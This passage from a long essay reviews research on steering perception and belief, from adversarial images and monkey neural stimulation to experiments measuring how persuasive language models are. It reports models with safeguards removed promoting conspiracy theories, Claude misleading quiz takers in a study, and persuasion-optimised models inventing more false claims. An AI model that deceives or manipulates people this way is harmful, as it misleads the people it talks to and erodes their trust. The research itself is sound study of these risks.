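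The adversary depended heavily on an accurate model of its target. An adversary trained against a simple learning algorithm achieved a bias of only 58 per cent when the researchers ran it against their model of human players. The adversary also needed complete control over the rewards. A gambling app has that control while its users play, but few persuaders control everything their targets learn about a subject.

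### Images that fool computers and people

In 2013 researchers discovered that they could make an image-recognition network mislabel a photograph by changing its pixels very slightly. The network might confidently classify a bear as a truck, while a person would see the same bear with, at most, some faint noise. Such images became known as *adversarial examples*. To make one, a computer looks for the altered image that minimises

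−log P(target category | altered image)

without changing any pixel by more than a limit, ε. P is the probability that the network gives to the category the attacker wants, and the expression gets smaller as that probability rises. Pixel brightness runs from 0 to 255, so with ε = 2 the changes are tiny.

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tested whether adversarial images could affect people too. They couldn't calculate how each pixel affects a human brain, so they made images that fooled ten image-recognition networks at once, on the theory that such images might also fool people. They also blurred the networks' input towards the edges to imitate human eyesight. They flashed the images to 38 people for about a fifteenth of a second, followed by a burst of random patterns, and asked questions like "cat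 or dog?"

Sometimes neither answer was right. A participant might have to call an aeroplane a cat or a dog after the researchers had altered the picture so that neural networks would classify it as a dog. People chose the targeted answer more than half the time, most clearly for spiders and snakes. When one of the answers was correct, they made more errors on altered images than on images with the same alteration added upside down. Any added noise makes a picture harder to recognise, so the upside-down version served as a control with the same amount of noise.

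With ε = 32, these changes were big enough to notice, and people with unlimited time generally still named the right animal. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) removed the time limit and used much smaller changes. In one experiment, 389 people saw pairs of almost identical pictures. Both might show the same omelette, with one altered towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". Half of the time people were asked which picture looked more like a cat, and the other half which looked more like a truck.

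With ε = 2, people gave the answer the researchers were aiming for on 52 per cent of trials, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. A neural network that was not used to make the images gave that answer on 85.3 per cent. The effect on people grew with larger changes but stayed modest. The same pair of pictures led to different answers depending on the question, so people can't simply have been picking the sharper or more distorted picture.

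In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) replied sceptically to earlier work. They found that people agreed only weakly with networks about what adversarial images showed, and that much of the agreement came from educated guesses based on superficial features such as colour. When they controlled for such features, agreement fell almost to chance. A result of 52 per cent is not far from chance either, although with so many participants it is unlikely to be luck.

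Both teams worried about political uses of altered images. Elsayed and colleagues suggested that someone might alter a politician's photograph to make him look more or less trustworthy, and Veerabadran and colleagues pointed out that an effect too weak to matter for one person could still be reliable across a population. Neither team tested judgments of trustworthiness. The 2-point effect also came from people who had nothing else to go on, because omelettes don't look much like cats. People made few mistakes when Veerabadran and colleagues asked them what an altered picture showed, even with ε = 16.

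### Stronger changes to images

Engineers can make a network harder to fool by including adversarial examples in its training. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, found that altered images designed with such a network affect people far more than those designed with an ordinary one. The 119 participants, recruited online, saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose one of nine animal categories. The researchers limited the total change to each image to 30 units on a scale where two unrelated photographs are typically about 130 apart.

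At that limit, about 90 per cent of people's answers no longer matched the original animal. When the researchers aimed for a particular animal, people named it 60 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent by chance. Images changed by the same amount using an ordinary network had almost no effect. Longer viewing, up to 0.8 seconds, made little difference.

This is by far the largest effect reported for such images, but much of it may not be an illusion. A photograph of a dog with a frog's recognisable features in its fur is partly a picture of a frog, so a person who answers "frog" is hardly making a mistake. Elsayed and colleagues could say that they had fooled people because a viewer with plenty of time still saw the original animal. That is less likely to hold with the stronger changes. The method may be adding a second animal to the picture efficiently rather than controlling what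 the viewer perceives. Gaziv and colleagues nevertheless warned that malicious actors might use such knowledge to disrupt people's perception without their consent.

### Driving neurons in monkeys

In 2019 Pouya Bashivan, Kohitij Kar and James DiCarlo fitted a neural network to recordings from V4, a middle stage of the visual system, in macaque monkeys. They used it to create pictures meant to make chosen neurons fire as fast as possible. The pictures looked like odd textures and made the neurons fire about 40 per cent more than natural photographs did. The team could also raise activity at one recording site while keeping its neighbours fairly quiet.

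In *Fooling the primate brain with minimal, targeted image manipulation*, Yuan and colleagues (2020) altered pictures of human faces, monkey faces and noise so that face-selective neurons in monkeys responded as if the pictures belonged to a different category. The altered pictures also misled human viewers, but the changes were fairly obvious.

DiCarlo's laboratory has since moved to the inferior temporal cortex, the last stage of the visual pathway that recognises objects. In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations* (2025), Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues spent one day recording the responses of about ten sites in a monkey's brain to more than 10,000 photographs. Overnight they fitted a model to the recordings and used it to make almost imperceptible changes to new photographs. The next day they tested the altered photographs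 on the same monkey.

At one site, ordinary photographs produced between 54 and 294 signals per second, while the altered ones produced 514 on average. Across four experiments with more complicated targets, the intended change was typically about two-thirds of a site's natural range, and about two and a half times as large as the unintended changes. As a demonstration, the team split the MIT logo into eleven columns. For each column, they made pictures meant to raise the activity of six sites in the right pattern. The logo was recognisable when they plotted the monkey's responses side by side.

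Delgado had to find useful spots for his electrodes by trial and error. Gaziv and colleagues could choose a pattern of activity in advance and produce it with light entering the eye. This is probably the closest that real research has come to the signal in Vaz's weapon, but there are large obstacles to using it as one:

- The researchers needed implanted electrodes to fit the model to each monkey's brain, and the model still overestimated how well the pictures would work.
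- They had to calculate a new alteration for every photograph. Their model predicted no overall effect from a fixed pattern added to any picture.
- They controlled about ten sites in a region with roughly ten million neurons.
- They did not test whether the monkeys saw, felt or did anything differently.

The team speculated that augmented-reality glasses might one day deliver such changes, and that the effects might reach connected regions such as the amygdala, which is involved in emotion. Research on the amygdala is at an earlier stage. *Understanding Human Amygdala Function with Artificial Neural Networks* describes images generated to excite models of the human amygdala and its subregions. These images might make people feel something, but finding out would require testing them on people.

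### Sentences that drive the language network

Words reach the brain regions that process meaning more directly than altered photographs do. In *Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models* (2024), Tuckute, Sathe and colleagues scanned five people while they read 1,000 six-word sentences. The scans measured blood oxygen, which rises when a brain region works harder. The researchers used GPT2-XL, the largest version of GPT-2, to turn each sentence into a list of numbers. They then trained a model to predict from those numbers how strongly the *language network*, a set of regions in the left half of the brain, would respond.

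They then used the model to search about 1.8 million sentences from existing texts, and picked the 250 with the highest predicted response and the 250 with the lowest. In three new people, the high-response sentences raised activity by 85.7 per cent compared with ordinary sentences, and the low-response ones cut it by 97.5 per cent. In four more people, scanned with a different procedure, the rise was 12.9 per cent and the fall was 56.6 per cent. The effects went in the same direction both times, but their size is uncertain because so few people were tested and the results differed so much.

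"Turin loves me not, nor will" and "Buy sell signals remains a particular" produced strong responses in the language network, while "We were sitting on the couch" produced a very weak one. The network responds most strongly to surprising, slightly malformed sentences and very little to easy ones, so its activity measures something like effort. Reading the Turin sentence does not make someone believe anything about Turin, and a persuader who wanted to be understood would do better with the sentence about the couch.

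### The Pokémon seizures

A television broadcast has already accidentally triggered involuntary reactions in many people. On 16 December 1997, an episode of the cartoon *Pokémon* on Japanese television showed red and blue light flashing about twelve times a second for a few seconds. Ambulances took nearly 700 viewers, most of them children, to hospital. Many had suffered seizures, often for the first time. Thousands more later reported milder symptoms such as headaches, though anxiety after the news coverage may have caused some of these.

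The cause was photosensitive epilepsy, in which flashing light makes large groups of neurons fire together. Several million people watched the episode, so well under one in a thousand needed an ambulance. As in Vinge's novel, a picture on a screen affected only people who were already susceptible, though here the susceptibility came from the way their brains worked rather than from a virus.

Viewers only had to look at the screen for the flashes to work, and understanding what was happening would not have protected them. In 2016 a man used the same effect deliberately, sending a flashing image to Kurt Eichenwald, an American journalist with epilepsy, who had a seizure. But such an attacker cannot choose the response, because flashing light can disrupt a susceptible brain but cannot be adjusted in colour or timing to make someone trust a politician. Broadcasters can also protect viewers quite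 easily by limiting how fast and how brightly the picture flashes.

### False memories in mice

The experiments that came closest to writing content into a brain used mice. In 2013 Steve Ramirez, Xu Liu, Susumu Tonegawa and colleagues at MIT worked with genetically modified mice whose neurons could make a light-sensitive protein. A drug in the food blocked the protein, so the researchers could remove the drug for a while to label only the neurons active during that time.

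Researchers let a mouse explore a harmless box and labelled neurons that were active in its hippocampus, a region essential for memory. The next day they put the mouse in a different box and gave it mild electric shocks to the feet. At the same time, they shone light through a fibre into its brain to reactivate the labelled neurons. When they returned the mouse to the first box, it froze in fear, although nothing bad had ever happened to it there. It did not react this way in a third, unfamiliar box, so it had not become more fearful in general.

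In 2019 Gisella Vetere and colleagues trained mice without any real experience, by stimulating the neurons that respond to a certain smell together with a pathway that signals something unpleasant. The mice later avoided that smell, even though they had never encountered it before.

These changes lasted beyond the stimulation and affected behaviour, unlike anything in the image experiments. However, the researchers had to modify the animals genetically and operate on their brains. The mouse also formed the memory of the first box itself, by walking around, and the researchers attached fear to that memory without needing to know how the brain represented the box. "This place is dangerous" is about the simplest thing an animal can learn, and freezing is weak evidence that the mouse believed even that, since it may just have felt afraid.

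### Why steering a response is not controlling a belief

All these methods need a measurable target, such as a choice between two squares, a neuron's firing rate or the blood oxygen in a brain region. A belief doesn't correspond to any single measurable response. Someone who believes that a war is just may enlist, donate money, argue with her brother or keep quiet, depending on what else she believes and wants. A technique that made someone press a button marked "agree" would not make her do any of those things.

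Perception involves belief, so manipulating an image can produce some false beliefs. A person who mistakes a spider for a snake believes, for a moment, that there is a snake on the screen. But these beliefs are about what is in the picture, and a longer look often corrects them. No change to a photograph can make a viewer see in it that taxes should be lower. Making a politician's face look slightly more trustworthy would be a worrying intermediate case, but the voter would still have to decide how much a face should count.

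The experiments also had very few targets to choose from. Gaziv and colleagues could aim for one of nine animals, and Dezfouli and colleagues for one of two squares. Tuckute and colleagues' model predicts a single number for each sentence, and two sentences that contradict each other can easily get the same number, so the model cannot help anyone choose between them. Vaz's weapon had the same problem while it lacked higher semantic control.

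To extend the method to beliefs, researchers would have to know which pattern of brain activity corresponds to a given belief in a given person. Nobody knows this for even one belief, and the pattern would probably differ between people, because what someone means by "just" or "war" depends on years of her own memories. A persuader who uses language doesn't need to know the pattern. He can put any proposition into a sentence and the listener will work out what it means, though she can also decide that it is false.

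## Language models become as persuasive as ordinary people, from 2023

OpenAI did not test whether GPT-2's essay on recycling could change anyone's mind, but researchers later ran such tests on newer models, starting with short written messages. In *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (2025), Bai and colleagues found that messages by GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on subjects such as gun control persuaded people about as much as human-written messages did. *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (2025) compared 24 models in an experiment with 25,982 Americans, who each read either one message of 150 to 250 words or none. Larger models wrote more persuasive messages, but further increases in size helped less and less.

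OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Unlike a written message, it could answer the reader's objections, and it could talk to millions of people at once, which the Miami canvassers could not. In late 2023, researchers began to measure how persuasive such models were in conversation.

### GPT-4 in online debates

For *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues recruited 900 Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant got a side to argue on a question such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms. The opponent was either another participant or GPT-4, and some opponents received the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement from 1 to 5 before and after a debate of about ten minutes.

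When GPT-4 had the personal information, the odds that a participant ended up agreeing more with the opponent were 81.2 per cent higher than in a debate between two people without such information. If the two kinds of opponent were equally persuasive, the odds of GPT-4 beating the human in a comparison without ties would be 1 to 1. Raising them by 81.2 per cent makes them 1.812 to 1, which as a probability is

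1.812 / (1 + 1.812) = 0.644

GPT-4 was the more persuasive opponent in 64 per cent of the comparisons that did not end in a tie. With the margin of error, the true figure could be between 56 and 72 per cent. The share of people GPT-4 won over is a different figure, and was much smaller. By a simpler calculation, participants who faced the personalised GPT-4 finished 0.36 points closer to their opponent on the five-point scale than those who faced a person, equivalent to 9 points on a scale from 0 to 100.

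The human opponents also set a low standard for comparison. Participants had to argue for a side themselves, and people often persuade themselves of what they are arguing. In every condition except the one with the personalised GPT-4, participants tended to move away from their opponent's position. The human debaters were amateurs working against the clock. They had no time set aside to study the personal information, which did not measurably help them.

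Without personal information, GPT-4 did about as well as a human. The difference between GPT-4 with and without this information comes from only 150 debates of each kind, and one that large would arise by chance about one time in 25 if the information had no effect. Salvi and colleagues found no difference in writing style between the two versions. They suspected that GPT-4 had used the information to choose which issues to bring up.

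### Conspiracy beliefs

Conspiracy theories are a harder test of persuasion than school uniforms, on which few people have fixed views. Psychologists have long thought that people who believe conspiracy theories need to believe them and will ignore evidence against them. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, suspected instead that the usual counterarguments failed because they were too general. For example, a believer may have read a lot about the collapse of a particular building on 11 September 2001, and a leaflet on conspiracy theories will not discuss it.

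Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that had convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4, then argued against both for three rounds. A control group talked to the model about something unrelated. The conversations reduced belief in the theory by about 20 per cent, and the effect was still there two months later. Participants also became less inclined to believe other conspiracy theories that the conversations hadn't covered.

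A fall of 20 per cent would take someone from 80 to 64 on a scale from 0 to 100, so the typical participant had doubts afterwards but still leaned towards the theory. About a quarter ended below 50. Even so, one short conversation rarely changes a strongly held belief this much, and most effects in persuasion research fade much faster.

In 2026 *Science*, which had published the paper, warned readers about problems with it. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* reports that the team had applied its rules for screening participants inconsistently, and that an error in merging code had added spurious rows to the public data. Costello and colleagues released corrected data that September. The main analyses now cover 2,044 believers, and the reduction is still about 20 per cent. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy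 theories* reports that the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students got the same result in two experiments of their own, which is more reassuring than a reanalysis of the same data.

Other experiments tested why the conversations work. *Just the facts* tested eight versions of the conversation on 1,297 people. The effect persisted in most versions but largely disappeared when the model had to argue without facts. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* found, with 955 people, that the conversations also worked when participants thought they were talking to a human, so the effect does not depend on people trusting machines more. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, found that conversations with a different model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also reduced belief among 1,224 people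 who believed such theories.

If the method persuades people by giving them facts, it should work less well for events about which few facts are known. The team tested this after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and again after the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* reports that 1,514 American adults who suspected a conspiracy either talked to a chatbot built on Google's Gemini models, read a fact sheet, or discussed with an AI whether cats or dogs make better companions. The chatbot said when nobody yet knew the answer. It lowered belief by about seven points out of 100, roughly half the 16 points that a 20 per cent fall from 80 would be.

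A chatbot can also talk people into conspiracy theories. Welingelichte Kringen's *ChatGPT heeft verrassend veel invloed op je overtuigingen*, a Dutch news article from June 2026, mentions experiments in which adapted versions of existing chatbots did so. In one, released by Costello, Pennycook, Rand and others in January 2026, GPT-4o argued either for or against a theory that the participant was unsure about. With its safeguards removed, the model raised belief in the theories about as much as it lowered belief, and the ordinary version did nearly as well. When the researchers told it to use only accurate information, it became much worse at promoting the theories.

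These participants started out unsure, so the experiment does not show that a chatbot could convince someone who firmly believes in the Moon landings that they were fake. But it counts towards the second criterion for irresistible persuasion, free choice of belief, because the same model could push the same people in either direction. The model was more persuasive when arguing for the truth only if it was required to make truthful arguments.

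### Claude against paid human persuaders

Salvi's human debaters had little reason to try hard, but *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) tested people who were paid to persuade. (Other researchers often cite this paper under the name of Philipp Schoenegger, who led an earlier version.) Of the 1,242 participants, 888 took a quiz and 354 tried to influence some of them by live chat. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and persuaders earned money when their quiz taker chose the answer they had to promote. Other quiz takers chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and a control group took the quiz alone.

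Each of the ten questions had two possible answers. The persuader had to promote the correct answer on about half of the questions and the wrong answer on the rest. Quiz takers knew that their partner might be a human or an AI, and that the advice might not be helpful.

| The persuader promoted | Followed Claude | Followed a human |
|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | 88.6% | 85.1% |
| The wrong answer | 45.7% | 35.4% |
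| All questions together | 67.5% | 59.9% |

Claude beat the paid humans at both tasks, and its lead was larger when it was misleading people. Most people it tried to mislead still chose correctly, and some of the 45.7 per cent who didn't would have picked the wrong answer anyway, so Claude deceived a smaller share than that. Quiz takers also had little reason to resist, since few people have strong feelings about a trivia question, and someone who does not know the answer has good reason to listen to a partner who sounds sure. Liu and colleagues found that Claude's messages expressed more conviction than the human ones.

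Claude became less persuasive as the quiz went on, while the human persuaders did not. People seem to have noticed that Claude was often wrong despite sounding very confident. This would matter more to a persuader who meets the same person every day than to one who needs only a single vote or payment.

The human persuaders were ordinary Prolific users who could earn a bonus. None had worked as a salesman, lawyer or champion debater, and no large experiment tested AI against such people until 2026.

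### Voters in three countries

Hause Lin and colleagues tested persuasion on a choice that people care about more (*Nature*, 2025). Before the 2024 US presidential election, over 2,000 Americans talked for about six minutes with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale. The pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters by about 1.5 points. In similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, the chatbots moved opposition voters by around 10 points.

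Americans had been hearing about Trump for nine years, which may be why their views shifted less. Kalla and Broockman had given a similar reason why leaflets and phone calls fail in general elections. Most of the likely Trump voters would have needed a far larger shift than 3.9 points to prefer Harris.

The team's announcement, *AI political persuasion papers in Nature+Science*, describes the effects as larger than those usually seen from video advertisements. The researchers also found a large effect on Massachusetts residents' support for a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. The models mostly persuaded people with relevant facts and evidence, and rarely used sophisticated psychological techniques. Some of their claims were wrong, and in all three countries the models made more inaccurate claims when they argued for right-wing candidates.

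### Separating the causes of persuasiveness

By 2025 it was clear that chatbots could persuade people, but the experiments differed too much to show what made one chatbot more persuasive than another. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tried to find out by varying one thing at a time. They had 19 models argue with British adults about 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared them with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Participants could leave after two turns and still get paid, but on average they stayed for seven turns and nine minutes.

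The paper's total of 76,977 participants is the sum of three experiments, with 29,560, 27,605 and 19,812 participants. Anyone who took part in more than one counts more than once, so the number of different people may be well below the total. There were more than 91,000 persuasive conversations, because people in the first experiment could have two.

| What the researchers changed | Gain in persuasion (percentage points) |
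|---|---|
| A conversation instead of a 200-word message | 2.9 to 3.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | 3.5 |
| A reward model added to open-source models | 2.3 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| A reward model added to commercial models | 0.6 |
| Personalisation | 0.4 |
| Training on successful conversations | 0.3 (may be chance) |

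The study in the first row is the clearest evidence so far that conversation itself makes a model more persuasive. A static message by GPT-4.5, then one of OpenAI's largest models, moved people by about 7 points, and a conversation with the same model moved them by 10.5. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) had found no clear advantage for interactive messages over a generic one, but its experiments were much smaller. In the first-row study, between 36 and 42 per cent of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month.

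**Model size.** To measure size, the researchers used the amount of computing power that went into a model's initial training. They found that persuasiveness rose with its logarithm:

gain in points = 1.59 × log₁₀(new computing power / old computing power)

Multiplying the computing power by 10 therefore adds 1.59 points, and multiplying it by 100 adds about 3.2. The relationship was reliable among open-source models that the team had given identical further training, but not among commercial models, probably because each company does its further training differently. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok-3 (from Elon Musk's company xAI), although both were thought to be much larger.

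**Post-training** is the further training that shapes how a finished language model behaves. The two versions of GPT-4o were about the same size and apparently differed only in their post-training, but the newer one was 3.5 points more persuasive. That is more than the formula predicts from a hundredfold increase in computing power. OpenAI does not publish its methods, so outsiders cannot tell what caused the change, or whether OpenAI knew about it.

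The team also tried two kinds of post-training of its own. In the first, it trained models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations, but this made little difference. The second used a *reward model*, a separate AI trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one the reward model scored highest.

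This raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, an open-source model small enough to run on a good laptop, from about 6 points to about 9, as high as the older GPT-4o. Commercial models gained much less, perhaps because their drafts were so similar that selecting the best one with the reward model made little difference.

**Personalisation.** The researchers put people's initial opinions and reasons into the prompt, trained models on personal data such as age and party, and gave the same data to a reward model. On average these methods added 0.4 points, and none added more than 1. Argyle and colleagues also found that customised messages had no clear advantage over a generic one. These results are hard to reconcile with the large benefit Salvi and colleagues reported, which may have been partly luck, since they had far fewer participants. Personal data may also add little once a conversation is under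 way, because people tell the chatbot what they care about. The evidence does not support the common fear that AI will persuade people mainly by knowing everything about them.

**Prompting.** Each model received one of eight instructions, most of them based on theories of persuasion. The most effective instruction was to present plenty of facts and evidence. It produced an average effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for an instruction simply to be as persuasive as possible. An instruction to use deep canvassing, the method that had worked in Miami, was less effective than the simple one. So was an instruction to use moral reframing, which ties an argument to the listener's values.

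### Persuasiveness and accuracy

Many of these results were related to *claim density*, the number of fact-checkable claims a persuader makes in a conversation. The newer GPT-4o made more than 25 such claims when told to use facts, and fewer than 10 otherwise. Across the eight instructions, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Across all conditions, claim density accounted for 44 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness.

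This is a correlation, and an instruction to use more facts may also change other things, such as how long or how confident the replies are. Researchers did not test claim density directly until 2026. But the explanation is plausible, because no human can type 25 relevant claims in nine minutes, and someone who reads that many will probably find a few she can't answer.

She may also be unable to check them. Hackenburg and colleagues had a model with web search rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. Overall, 81 per cent of the claims were more accurate than not. The changes that made models more persuasive tended to lower that figure:

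- The newer GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 78 to 62 per cent when it had instructions to use facts.
- Its share of accurate claims was about 12.5 points lower than that of the older, less persuasive version.
- The reward model made open-source models slightly less accurate, by 2.2 points.

The evidence suggests that false claims don't persuade better than true ones. When the team told one large open-source model to make things up, it made somewhat more false claims but was no more persuasive. Among conversations with the same number of claims, those with more false ones were no more persuasive either. The more likely explanation for the false claims is that a model that has to produce a lot of evidence runs out of good evidence and starts to invent it. If so, a persuader would lose little by being honest, except that honesty may limit how many claims it can make.

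Finally, the team estimated that combining the most effective model, prompt and training would have an average effect of 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who disagreed at the start, and that almost 30 per cent of the model's claims would be inaccurate. The persuasive effect is large by the standards of the field. The Army's film about the Battle of Britain changed one opinion by a similar amount, but that was measured differently and the film took nearly an hour.

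The researchers doubted that these effects would carry over fully to ordinary life, where few people choose to spend nine minutes arguing about politics with a machine that presents them with a lot of evidence.

### Why a meta-analysis found no difference

In December 2025, Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, reported that language models and humans were about equally persuasive. A meta-analysis combines the results of separate studies. Because these use different scales, it first converts each result to a common measure, here *Hedges' g*:

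g = (average effect of the AI − average effect of the humans) / standard deviation

The measure, g, also includes a small correction for studies with few participants. Combining 12 results from 7 studies, with 17,422 participants in total, gave g = 0.02. If the standard deviation is 25 points on a 0 to 100 scale, AI did half a point better than people, with a margin of error from about 1 point worse to 2 points better.

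The meta-analysis includes two of the experiments in which AI beat people, and its overall result differs from theirs mostly because of the other studies it includes. Seven of its 12 results come from single messages, and five of those seven used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. Almost half of the participants were in one project that compared Claude with human campaign material and found little difference. The search ended in May 2025, and studies had to compare an AI directly with humans. That ruled out the experiments by Costello and colleagues and by Hackenburg and colleagues, which compared people who talked to an AI with people who had no persuasive conversation.

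The results behind this average also varied a lot, and about three-quarters of the variation reflected real differences between the studies rather than chance. Hölbling and colleagues separately tested whether the model, the subject, or the choice between a conversation and a single message explained the variation, but none made a significant difference.

A statistical model that combined format, topic and language model explained 82 per cent of the variation in the results. Conversations did better than single messages, health topics better than politics, and GPT-4 better than Claude. But the statistical model had to estimate six numbers from 12 results, and with so little data it can fit almost anything. It also implied that GPT-3 was more persuasive than GPT-4, which is hard to believe. Better evidence from elsewhere supports the advantage of conversation, but the other findings are best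 ignored until there are more studies.

### Frontier models and campaign advertisements

The project that had found little difference between Claude and campaign material soon had a different result. Kalla, who had combined the 49 field experiments on campaign contact, helped produce both results. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) ran the first study in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* in August 2025, with 12,988 participants. Some talked to Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 or Grok 4. Others watched either a 30-to-60-second video of a person making the case or something unrelated to politics.

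The researchers counted how many people supported the chatbot's position afterwards, rather than measuring an average shift on a scale. When the subject was whether illegal immigrants should pay the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge residents, the chatbots raised support by 20.3 percentage points and the video by 13.5. Chatbots arguing against a $15 hourly minimum wage raised opposition by 13.6 points. A technical fault had replaced the minimum-wage video with a blank page, so the researchers used a figure from their earlier project, adjusted to 5.9 points.

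Claude was the most persuasive on both issues, and Grok was the least persuasive or close to it. The instruction to use facts and evidence, which had worked well for Hackenburg and colleagues, made no overall difference. It cut GPT-4.1's effect from 17.1 points to 12.7 and raised the other models' effects by less than 2 points. Claim density may matter less than it seemed, or some models may handle long lists of facts badly.

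A second study, in November 2025, tested newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, on 6,157 participants. This time every chatbot argued against the participant's own view. Claude again did best and Grok worst. The companies have released much more capable models since.

The comparison with the video is a little unfair, because a typical chatbot wrote over 600 words and could answer objections, while the human in the video had a minute at most and could not. It is still useful to a campaign, which has to choose between the tools it can afford. The size of the video's effect is a bigger reason for caution. The video moved 13.5 per cent of people, whereas Kalla and Broockman had found in field experiments that campaign contact had no average effect on people's choice of candidate in general elections. Some of the gap comes from the difference between a policy and a candidate. The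 rest probably comes from asking people right after they have paid attention to a message, which would also inflate the chatbots' results.

### Which training stage matters

The most recent experiment on post-training suggests that its effects are harder to predict than the 2025 results implied. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) started with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, as the earlier team had. Their version had already been modified to refuse fewer requests, but it still sometimes declined to make a text more persuasive. So they first trained it on text from conspiracy websites, which stopped the refusals. They then trained it on persuasive arguments, and finally on pairs of arguments for the same claim, so that it would learn to prefer the one that had changed more minds.

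They saved a copy of the model after each stage and had each copy write texts on ten political issues, such as whether to abolish the penny. Each of the 835 participants read either a neutral text or personalised texts written by one of the three copies or by GPT-4. Training on persuasive arguments made the model 0.30 standard deviations more persuasive than it had been after the conspiracy stage. The last stage added only 0.03, and GPT-4 did no better than the neutral text.

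Hackenburg and colleagues had found nearly the reverse, that imitating persuasive examples barely helped, while learning to pick the best of several replies did help. The methods differed, however. Their reward model chose between replies during a live conversation, whereas the last stage in this study changed how the model wrote fixed texts. With about 167 people in each group, the margin of error is also about 0.2 standard deviations either way, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect of GPT-4 or of the last stage. The effect of training depended on participants' initial views.

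## AI out-persuades human experts, 2026

Most of the people who lost to chatbots in these experiments had no special skill at persuasion. *This House Debates AI* tested Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-source model, against 20 experienced human debaters in 100 debates, each judged by five raters. The model won 51.2 per cent of its debates and had the sixth-best average score of the 21 contestants. That puts it roughly level with the humans at debating, but the raters judged how well each side debated, which doesn't show whether either side changed anyone's mind.

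In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) measured changes of mind in four experiments run between October 2025 and May 2026. Newer models competed with several kinds of human persuader, including champion debaters and professional canvassers. Across 18,978 conversations with 6,923 persuadees, AI was more persuasive than every group of humans. In *Import AI 462* (2026), Jack Clark called the results "definitive" for persuasion by text.

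### How the contest worked

The researchers recruited 295 human persuaders. The *random laypeople* were ordinary users of Prolific, the website Salvi and colleagues had also used. The *tournament winners* were Prolific users who had come through four rounds of an online persuasion contest. The *elite debaters* had competed at world championships. They chose their issues, researched them in advance, and held about five practice conversations each with real persuadees. The 19 *professional canvassers* came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations with the public. They earned £140 an hour and received the issues a week ahead. The experts also competed for £1,000 bonuses.

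The first three experiments covered ten British policy questions. A persuader might argue that the UK should keep the monarchy, raise the state pension age, or return historic objects such as the Parthenon Marbles. Persuadees rated the position on three scales from 0 to 100, and the researchers averaged the three ratings. A computer then randomly assigned each persuadee to talk with a human persuader, a persuasive AI, or a control AI that discussed something non-political. After the conversation, persuadees rated the position again.

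The two sides alternated messages for up to ten turns. Persuadees could stop after the second turn, but the typical conversation lasted six turns and 14 minutes. Nobody told them whether their partner was a person or a machine. The AI persuaders were versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini. In these three experiments, they were all instructed to use plenty of information, the strategy that had worked best in the team's 2025 experiments.

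### AI's lead over each group

On average, the AI persuaders moved people 12.9 percentage points towards their position, compared with the control group. Subtracting AI's lead over a group of humans from this figure gives that group's approximate effect.

| Human persuaders | AI's lead (points) | Effect of the humans (points, approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 8.2 | 5 |
| Tournament winners | 5.6 | 7 |
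| Elite debaters | 4.6 | 8 |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 | 7 |

Skill helped the humans, since the elite debaters were well over 50% more persuasive than the random laypeople. But AI outperformed the debaters by more than the debaters outperformed the laypeople. Despite their thousands of conversations, the canvassers did no better than the tournament winners, though they were used to speaking with people and here they had to type.

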